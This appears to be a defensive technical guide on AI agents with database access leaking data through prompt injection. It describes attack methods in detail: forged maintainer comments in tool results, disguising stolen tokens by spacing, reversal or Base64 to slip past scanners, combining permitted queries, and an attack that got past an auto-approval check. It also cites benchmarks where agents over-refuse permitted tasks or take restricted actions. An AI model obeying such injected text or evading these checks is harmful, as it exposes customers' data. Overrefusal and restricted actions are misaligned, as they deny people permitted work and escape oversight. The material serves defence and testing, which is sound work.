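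None of these figures comes from an agent that reads support tickets and has a database connection, so a builder of one can't assume the lowest figure applies. Some vendors also publish few figures. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 covered four kinds of use, while OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks on connectors, and Google published no injection figures for Gemini 3.

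### What a 1% rate means over many attempts

A rate of 1% sounds low. Anthropic has reported that figure for a test in which the attacker adapts and combines known techniques, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

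1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, so an outsider who files 100 tickets has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The chance first exceeds 50% at the 69th ticket. This assumes that the agent reads every ticket, as a helpdesk agent normally does.

Real attempts are not independent. Here is the formula's prediction next to some measured results, including those for Opus 4.5 in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*:

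| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, probably because attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and soon succeed in others. Suppose attacks always succeed against one company in a hundred and never succeed against the other 99. The average success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100. A builder can't tell from an average in someone else's test which kind of set-up they have. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt can also succeed more often than the formula predicts.

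### Classifiers on incoming text

A classifier can read each ticket before the agent does and hold back those that look like injections. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Llama Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta, flagged 326 of 935 ordinary injected instructions (about 35%). The test used GPT-5.2, which obeyed only 0.2% of the instructions even without a detector.

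If a detector catches 35% of attempts, the success rate per attempt falls from 1% to 0.65%, and the chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts falls from 63% to about 48%. If it catches 90%, that chance falls to about 10%. These figures hold only if the detector misses attacks at random. An attacker who can test attacks against the detector will send only those it misses.

Support tickets are hard for a detector because customers write them to make ordinary requests, such as "Please ignore my last message and cancel the order." Suppose a helpdesk receives 5,000 tickets a month, ten of them malicious, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would then review about 50 harmless tickets a month to find three or four attacks.

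Detecting even a few attacks may be a filter's main benefit. If the company blocks an account after its first flagged attack, the attacker cannot keep trying. Someone who gets only five attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. A warning in the prompt, by contrast, does not alert the company to an attack, whether or not the warning works.

### Scanning what goes out

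A builder can also check each write for secrets before anyone outside sees it. This works well for tokens of a known format. If all of a company's tokens start with `tk-` followed by at least 20 letters or digits, a database constraint can refuse any message that contains one:

```sql
alter table support_messages
add constraint no_tokens
check (body !~ 'tk-[A-Za-z0-9]{20,}');
```

Postgres checks the finished row, so the constraint catches the token whether the agent copies it in a single statement or types it into a second one. The constraint also applies to the service role, which bypasses row-level security. The agent's role must not own the table, or an injected instruction could make the agent drop the constraint. The refused row can still leak through error messages and logs.

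Spacing out or reversing the token gets it past the scanner's pattern, as it would a trigger. The scanner can undo the tricks its builder knows about, but the attacker can use others.

Scanning works poorly for customer records, which have no fixed format. "The garage is three months behind with its payments" discloses the contents of several invoices without repeating a word of them. Even an exact value, such as an amount of 480, may come from the bakery's invoice or the garage's, and the scanner can't reliably allow or block it without a record of whose invoice the agent read. A second model can judge the meaning of a reply, as the checker in FlowSeal does, but it can also make mistakes.

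Even secrets are hard to protect. According to The Hacker News, the attacks that made coding agents leak their own secrets on GitHub got past guardrails GitHub had added to prevent this.

### What an approval prompt has to show

Many clients can pause before a tool call and ask the user to approve it. In the Supabase leak, a prompt showing the tool's name and the start of an `insert into support_messages` statement would have looked like any other reply. To recognise the leak, the developer needed four facts:

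| What the reviewer needs | In the Supabase leak | Where the client can get it |
|---|---|---|
| The source | Every row of `integration_tokens` | The record of the agent's earlier queries |
| The sink | A new message in ticket 118 | The tool call |
| The exact text | The whole message, with the tokens | The tool call |
| Who will read it | The customer, support staff and the developer | The permissions on the ticket |

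The client has to gather these facts with ordinary code rather than rely on the agent's summary, which an injected instruction can also influence.

The reviewer also has to see all of the text. Supabase warns of a "visibility attack", in which the user approves a call without seeing the part that is off screen. A client should wrap long lines and mark invisible characters, and a reviewer has good reason to refuse a message that is too long to read.

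A single-statement copy takes more work to review because the call contains only SQL, not the text that the database will store. The client can run the statement inside a transaction, show the reviewer the resulting row, and commit only if they approve. A reviewer who sees only the SQL has to work out what the row will contain.

Even a good approval prompt stops working if it appears too often. If an agent handles 30 tickets a day and makes six tool calls for each, an employee who must approve every call sees 180 prompts a day, nearly all harmless. Supabase advises users to keep manual approval on and warns against the "Always Approve" option, but says of user fatigue that "it will happen". Anthropic also acknowledges that constant requests make people pay less attention to what they authorise, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). To reduce these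 requests, Claude Code limits which files and network connections the agent can reach and lets it work within those limits without asking.

The subset rule can reduce prompts in the same way. Reading from the database needs no approval, and a client that keeps a session label can ask for approval only for writes the label would block. The employee might then see two prompts a day, each about a real disclosure. The person who answers should have authority over the data, which the employee who started the agent may not have.

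Another option is to let software answer the approval prompts. Claude Code's Auto Mode, the default since mid-August 2026, replaces many of them with an automatic safety check. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test its resistance to injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this product, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. The firm's result covers only the attacks it tried, which did not include Rehberger's.

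### When the facts on display are forged

Choi and colleagues describe an attack, agent data injection, that plants false facts instead of instructions. A tool result mixes trusted facts from a service, such as who wrote a comment, with text written by strangers. The attacker posts a comment containing text that imitates the layout of the tool result. An ordinary parser would still treat that text as part of the attacker's comment, but a model may take it for a separate comment by someone else.

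In one of the paper's demonstrations, a developer asked a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended in a GitHub discussion. An outsider had posted a comment there imitating one from the maintainer, and the agent proposed running the outsider's command. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all asked for approval, but in the reasoning they showed the developer, they attributed the command to the maintainer, so approving it looked sensible. In another demonstration, a planted product review made Claude in Chrome try to click a "Buy Now" button. It asked for permission to click but didn't say which button.

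Choi's *Agent Data Injection* reports that the browser attack still works with Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed that the attack is valid. When The Hacker News covered it in July 2026, the researchers knew of no fix, and nobody had publicly reported its use in a real attack.

These demonstrations led to purchases and malicious code, not leaked records, but the same forgery could be used to leak records. A customer might write a ticket that imitates a note from the finance department approving the release of an invoice. The agent would draft a reply containing the invoice and tell the employee that finance had agreed. The client should therefore take the note's author from the database column that records it, not from the agent's account. The developer in the GitHub case could have found the forgery by opening the discussion, but Choi and colleagues point out that checking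 by hand defeats the purpose of using an agent.

Filters did no better than the prompts. Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 108 data injections in the researchers' version of AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck, which uses a model to judge whether each action fits the user's request, allowed 94 of the attacks and referred 14 to a person. It gave an unrelated reason for 13 of the 14 referrals, so a reviewer would have investigated the wrong problem and might well have approved the action.

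Other defences reduced the success rate, at very different costs:

| Defence, with GPT-5.2 | Data injections that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names, which an attacker can't guess | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which applies a policy to each tool call | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in its strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

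A builder who controls the format of tool results could easily add random tags. The tags didn't help when the agent processed a whole list, for example by adding up transactions, because the model included the forged entry even though it had no tag. CaMeL's strict mode tracks data through every step, including the decisions that depend on it. It stopped every attack, but the agent could do little more than a third of its work.

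A forged note, however convincing, can't change the permissions on the agent's database account, so an agent that isn't allowed to read `invoices` can't copy data from that table into a draft.

### Where these measures are worth having

Warnings, filters and approval are most useful for a path that the company can't close, such as the one from stored tokens to customer replies in the agent that investigates broken integrations. Even if ordinary code compares the tokens, the token-format constraint is worth including because it adds almost no overhead, and an employee can approve the few replies that follow an unusual lookup. An open-source project that lets an agent post on public pull requests can't close that path either, because the page has to stay public.

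Several weak layers can be useful together, but multiplying their failure rates exaggerates the benefit. If the model obeys 1% of an attacker's instructions and the scanner misses 10% of secret tokens, the combined failure rate is 0.1% only if the two failures are independent. An attacker who asks for the token backwards gets it past the scanner, so the leak then depends only on whether the model obeys.

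How far to rely on warnings, filters and human approval should depend on how much harm a single leak would do. Leaking one renewal date is embarrassing, and a 2% risk of it may be acceptable if it lets staff answer customers faster. A leaked token can expose every account in another service, so the builder should make sure the agent can't access it, even if the model has a perfect test score. An agent with the one-ticket role doesn't need a person to approve each reply to keep data secret.

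## Testing for leaks and responding to one

A builder who has given an agent a narrow role still has to check that the role works as intended. A marker test runs the whole agent on planted values and searches for them in places they shouldn't reach. It can reveal sinks that nobody listed, but its result depends partly on how the model happens to behave. A direct test leaves out the model and attempts the forbidden copy with the agent's own credentials. It gives the same result every time but covers only the access rules.

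### Running a marker test

A marker is an invented value that exists in only one place, so anyone who finds it elsewhere knows which source it came from. Security teams have long planted fake credentials, known as honeytokens, to detect break-ins, and *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) applies the idea to agents that hold credentials. A marker test of an agent has five steps:

1. Copy the system, with its roles, policies, views, triggers and scheduled jobs, and fill the copy with invented data.
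2. Put a different marker in each restricted source. Where customers share a table, mark two customers' rows separately.
3. Put a test instruction in each field an outsider can fill in. It should ask the agent only to copy a restricted source into a place the outsider can read.
4. Give the agent ordinary tasks, such as summarising the open tickets, and reset the copy after each run.
5. Log in as each kind of user, search everything that user can open, and look for the markers. Include the sinks that reviews overlook, such as logs, notification emails and search results.

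A leak test must not be able to leak anything real. *The Framing Gap* (2026) plants a secret that unlocks nothing and replaces every tool with a stand-in that records its arguments without carrying out the call. A tester can use stand-ins for email and other outside services, but should keep a real database, because a stand-in lacks the triggers and views that could leak data.

*ContextLeak* (2025) uses three kinds of marker: random hexadecimal strings, rare words and false facts. A random string suits a token table because it can't turn up by chance. A false fact suits free text because it will probably survive a summary or translation that drops a random string. For example, the bakery's staff note could say that the bakery stores its flour in a lighthouse.

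The test instructions should vary too. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) has two versions of each of its ten attacks, one for an attacker who knows the table and column names and one for an attacker who doesn't. A tester should also ask the agent to make the copy in one statement and in two, and to disguise the marker. Some tests should span several sessions. In one scenario from *Ghost in the Agent*, the agent saves a confidential forecast in its memory and writes it into a report three days later.

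An exact search for a marker finds only undisguised copies. The tester can also search for the reversed, spaced-out and Base64 forms of each marker, but someone still has to read a sample of the outputs. *AgentLeak* (2026) collects events from seven channels in one store, then looks for leaks with a pattern-based tool, a model acting as judge, and a combination of the two.

Some leaks contain no marker. For example, an agent might set a ticket's priority based on a rival's unpaid invoices. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) counts exact copies separately from such derived values, and tests whether a person's income influences an answer that never states it. A builder can run a similar test by repeating the same task many times with the rival's invoices paid and many times with them unpaid. If the priorities an outsider sees differ between the two sets by more than chance, information about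 the invoices is leaking.

### Checking the test itself

A search may find no leaks because it is broken, so before relying on it, the tester should place a marker in each sink by hand and confirm that the search finds it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests whether agents respect company rules on ordinary requests. Zhao and Lin checked its scoring program on 284 cases designed to fool it. An early version scored 178 cases correctly, which rose to 266 after they added further checks for harm.

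A test for leaks also needs tasks the agent should complete, because otherwise an agent that does nothing would pass. Zhao and Lin pair each forbidden task with a permitted one that has the same business goal. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol avoided harm in 99.1% of forbidden runs, the best result among 12 models, but failed to complete 15.8% and 11.6% of the permitted runs.

Some of the tasks should leave out the record that would show whether an action is allowed. Six models took a restricted action in 10.3% of runs when the evidence was missing, and in 3.5% when a record showed that the action was forbidden. Most of the difference came from four privacy tasks, including one that required each person's consent, so it may not hold for other kinds of work.

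Some test runs should contain no planted instructions. *Silent Egress* reports 120 such runs in which the agent never contacted the attacker's server. If markers escape in runs like these, the agent is leaking data without an attacker, and a filter for injected instructions won't stop the leak.

### Testing the rules without the model

When a marker test finds no leak, either the rules blocked the copy or the model declined to make it. Zhao and Lin deliberately removed an access check from their test systems, leaving the model's judgement as the main protection. The 12 models caused harm in 12% of forbidden runs, and the weakest model did so in 37%. A builder can do the opposite and test the rules without the model.

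To test the one-ticket role described earlier, the tester logs in with an account the program created for ticket 118 and runs these statements. Ticket 119 belongs to another customer.

| Statement | Correct result |
|---|---|
| `select body from messages where ticket_id = 118` | Returns the public messages |
| `insert into messages (ticket_id, body) values (118, 'test')` | Succeeds |
| `select token from tokens` | Permission error |
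| `insert into messages (ticket_id, body) select 118, token from tokens` | Permission error |
| `select body from messages where ticket_id = 119` | Returns no rows |
| `insert into messages (ticket_id, body) values (119, 'test')` | Row-level security error |
| `update tickets set customer_id = 7 where id = 118` | Permission error |

The first two statements guard against a false pass. If the tester stays logged in as an administrator and switches to the agent's role with `set role`, the policies find no ticket and hide every row, because they look up the ticket by `session_user`, which `set role` doesn't change. The test of ticket 119 would then pass for the wrong reason, but the first statement would fail and reveal the mistake. Running each statement in its own transaction and rolling it back leaves no test messages behind.

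An agent that needs both tokens and replies can't pass this version of the test. If a flow policy protects the messages, the tester should try the copy as both an `update` and an `insert`, since the `SINK` clause in *Data Flow Control* covers both. The tester has to send the two-step copy through the program that enforces the session label. A short script can replace the model, calling that program first to read the token and then to post it. The program should refuse the second call.

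A series of permitted queries may also reveal something that no single query does. *FactGate* (2026) replayed a fixed sequence of 100 SQL statements against PostgreSQL with Passant enforcing a policy. Passant judges each statement separately, so it could not measure or limit the total data released. The paper's own gateway, which counts how much data an agent has received in total, refused probes once they reached its limit. The gateway's developers ran this comparison, but anyone can repeat the method with their own rules.

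### What a clean result supports

The formula for repeated attempts applies to tests too. If a system leaks in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no leak in 300 independent runs is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. It would therefore pass a 300-run test only about one time in 20, so a clean result puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other tests, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a good approximation:

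| Runs without a leak | Leak rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit applies only to the exact attack wordings in the test, in the proportions the tester used them. With ten test instructions and 30 runs of each, the 1% limit is for the average over all ten, while the limit for any one of them is 9.5%.

The runs also have to be independent. If the agent remembers earlier runs, or the client returns stored answers, 300 runs may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. A new model, tool or prompt requires a new test.

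A single leak, by contrast, proves the path is open, even if every other run is clean. The direct test doesn't need this calculation, because Postgres applies a grant the same way each time.

### An attack test on six data agents

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tests six agents that analyse company databases. Four are open-source (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two are commercial (Databricks' Genie Code and BigQuery's conversational agent). The researchers devised 14 attack techniques and used a language model to write 25 attacks for each, applying five templates to five databases. They finalised all 350 attacks before running any. They ran 275 of them on BigQuery's agent, because it supports only SQL. Running DB-GPT with three other models brought the total to 3,075 tests.

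| Attacker's goal | Techniques | Measure | Counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack the agent | Planted SQL; planted code; a long session that makes the agent forget its policy; forged access rights; combining permitted queries; getting the agent to combine them itself | How far the effect spreads, on five levels from nothing to the host machine or network | Any unauthorised effect |
| Mislead its user | False facts in tables; false facts in uploaded files; false rules in documents; forged policy documents | How close the answer comes to the attacker's figure | Within 10% |
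| Drain its resources | Costly queries; checking the same result in SQL and Python; many low-value searches; circular searches | Tokens and time, compared with an ordinary request | More than five times as much |

Three of the hijacking techniques exploit a mismatch between the agent's permissions and the user's, or the lack of any limit on what a session can reveal. These were their success rates:

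| Technique | Open-source agents | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged access rights | 24–56% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker combines permitted queries | 8–44% | 0% | 12% |
| Agent combines them itself | 20–40% | 4% | 12% |

Using a better model helped less against attacks that combined permitted queries than against forged rights. In DB-GPT, the combined-query attacks succeeded 44% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2, 32% with Gemini 3 Flash, 28% with GPT-5.2 and 16% with Sonnet 4.6. Each query in such an attack is legitimate on its own, so the model has little basis for refusing it.

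With 25 attacks per technique, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. DataInterpreter's rates were generally low because it failed to connect to the database in many runs. Databricks' agent often cited a security or product policy when it refused, which suggests that its instructions were partly responsible for the refusals. In the attacks that combine queries, the attacker is an employee who reads the agent's answers, so the test provides little evidence about outsiders who read a ticket.

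Wang and colleagues draw four recommendations from the results:

- Treat everything the agent reads from the database, including column comments and intermediate totals, as part of the security boundary.
- Treat wasted resources as a security risk, because an attacker can exhaust an agent without breaking any rule.
- Track what a session has disclosed in total, as well as checking each query.
- Set explicit rules for which source to believe when two conflict. Attacks that exploited the lack of such rules succeeded 80% to 88% of the time on the commercial agents.

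The third recommendation matters most for leaks, and neither grants nor row-level security can carry it out.

### What public benchmarks measure

AgentDojo, the most common test in the studies of labelling systems, measures whether an injected instruction achieves the attacker's goal and whether the agent still completes the user's task. Some of those goals involve sending data out. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents, that AgentDojo has no explicit privacy policy. It doesn't detect when an agent puts a private value somewhere it doesn't belong without an attacker asking for that. A good AgentDojo score is therefore weak evidence that an agent won't copy private data between tables.

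Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that follows data through a database, a document collection, tools, memory and other agents under one policy. A system could pass a separate test of each part and still leak a value that it reads from the database, saves in memory and later sends to another agent.

The closest direct measure of copying is *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,150 business tasks, such as registering a patient and then notifying another team. The benchmark specifies which tools need each private fact. Mock business systems record what each tool receives, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its work. Nobody attacks the agent in these tasks.

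Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for task success on the 1,150 tasks written for the benchmark. When a tool should not have received a private fact, the models disclosed it 17% to 29% of the time. Across the models, the rate was 51% for tickets and 35% for handoff notes, where agents summarize what they have read.

These rates overstate the risk of leaks to outsiders, because the benchmark checks whether a tool needs a fact, not who can read the result. Copying a customer's phone number into a staff-only ticket counts as a failure even if all the staff can already look it up. The agents also never saw the rules they were scored on.

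Other benchmarks cover related problems. OMNI-LEAK gives a database agent a private table and a public one, and plants the attack in the public table's department names. *PiSAs* (2026) measures whether one user's data reaches another user of a shared agent system. None of them can replace a marker test, because who can read a sink depends on each company's setup.

### Responding to a leak

Suppose a support worker notices a token in the bakery's ticket. The company should first stop the agent from writing anything else:

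```sql
alter role support_agent nologin;

select pg_terminate_backend(pid)
from pg_stat_activity
where usename = 'support_agent';
```

The first command blocks new logins, and the second closes any open connections. If the agent uses the service role, blocking that account would stop every other program that relies on it, so the company should shut down the agent's MCP server or withdraw its key instead. The company also has to switch off the agent's other tools, such as email.

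Next, an investigator saves the message and the agent's logs where few people can read them, then hides the message from the customer. Deleting the message without saving a copy would destroy evidence.

The company then has the service that issued the exposed token cancel it and issue a new one, because hiding the message doesn't help if the customer has already copied the token. It is safer to replace every token the agent read in that session, since the agent may have written others elsewhere in an altered form. The service's records may show whether anyone used the old token. A leaked salary or medical note can't be replaced, so it is more urgent to find out who has seen it.

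| Where copies may remain | What to do |
|---|---|
| Replies and other tables | Search for the value and its disguised forms, then remove them |
| Logs and error reports | Delete the value, or limit access to people who may read the source |
| Backups | Restrict access, and keep a list of what to delete again after a restore |
| Notifications | List the recipients and ask them to delete the message |
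| Search indexes and agent memory | Rebuild the index and clear the affected memory |

The last row can take the most work. Lahjouji and Colaco found that none of the privacy mechanisms in their survey deletes data already written to an agent's memory or an index.

To find out who read the token, the investigator looks up who opened the ticket between the time the agent wrote the token there and the time someone hid it. If the company has no record of page views, it should assume that everyone who could have read the ticket did. Who read the token can affect the company's legal duties. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, a company must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

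Before switching the agent back on, the builder should search other tickets for similar planted text, close the path, and add the attack to both tests.

### What the logs have to record

An investigator can answer these questions only if the system was already keeping the right records. *Ghost in the Agent* represents a run as a series of steps, each with a tool, its arguments and its result. Investigating a leak takes a few more fields:

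| Field | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Time, run and session identifiers | Which steps belong together |
| The requesting user and the database account | Whose request it was and whose permissions the agent used |
| Each tool call with its full arguments, including SQL | What the agent did |
| Table and key of each row the agent read | Which records it may have exposed |
| Identifier and full text of each item it wrote, including memory entries | Where the copies are |
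| Who could read the sink at that moment | Who may have seen them |
| The result of each check, and who approved the call | Why the write went through |
| Page views, downloads and email deliveries | Who received the data |

The last field comes from the website and mail server, so the company must be able to match their records with the agent's. When a leak spans sessions, identifiers for memory entries link the session that saved the data to the one that disclosed it.

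Logging the keys of the rows the agent read, instead of their contents, keeps much private data out of the log. The log still has to include the full text of each write, because a disguised token can't be recognised from an identifier. Since that text may contain private data, access to the log must be strictly limited.

The agent's account should not be able to change or delete the log, because an injected instruction could make the agent erase the evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, found that few systems report any protection of their records against tampering. A basic protection is to send each entry to a separate service as it is logged, through an account that can add records but not alter them.
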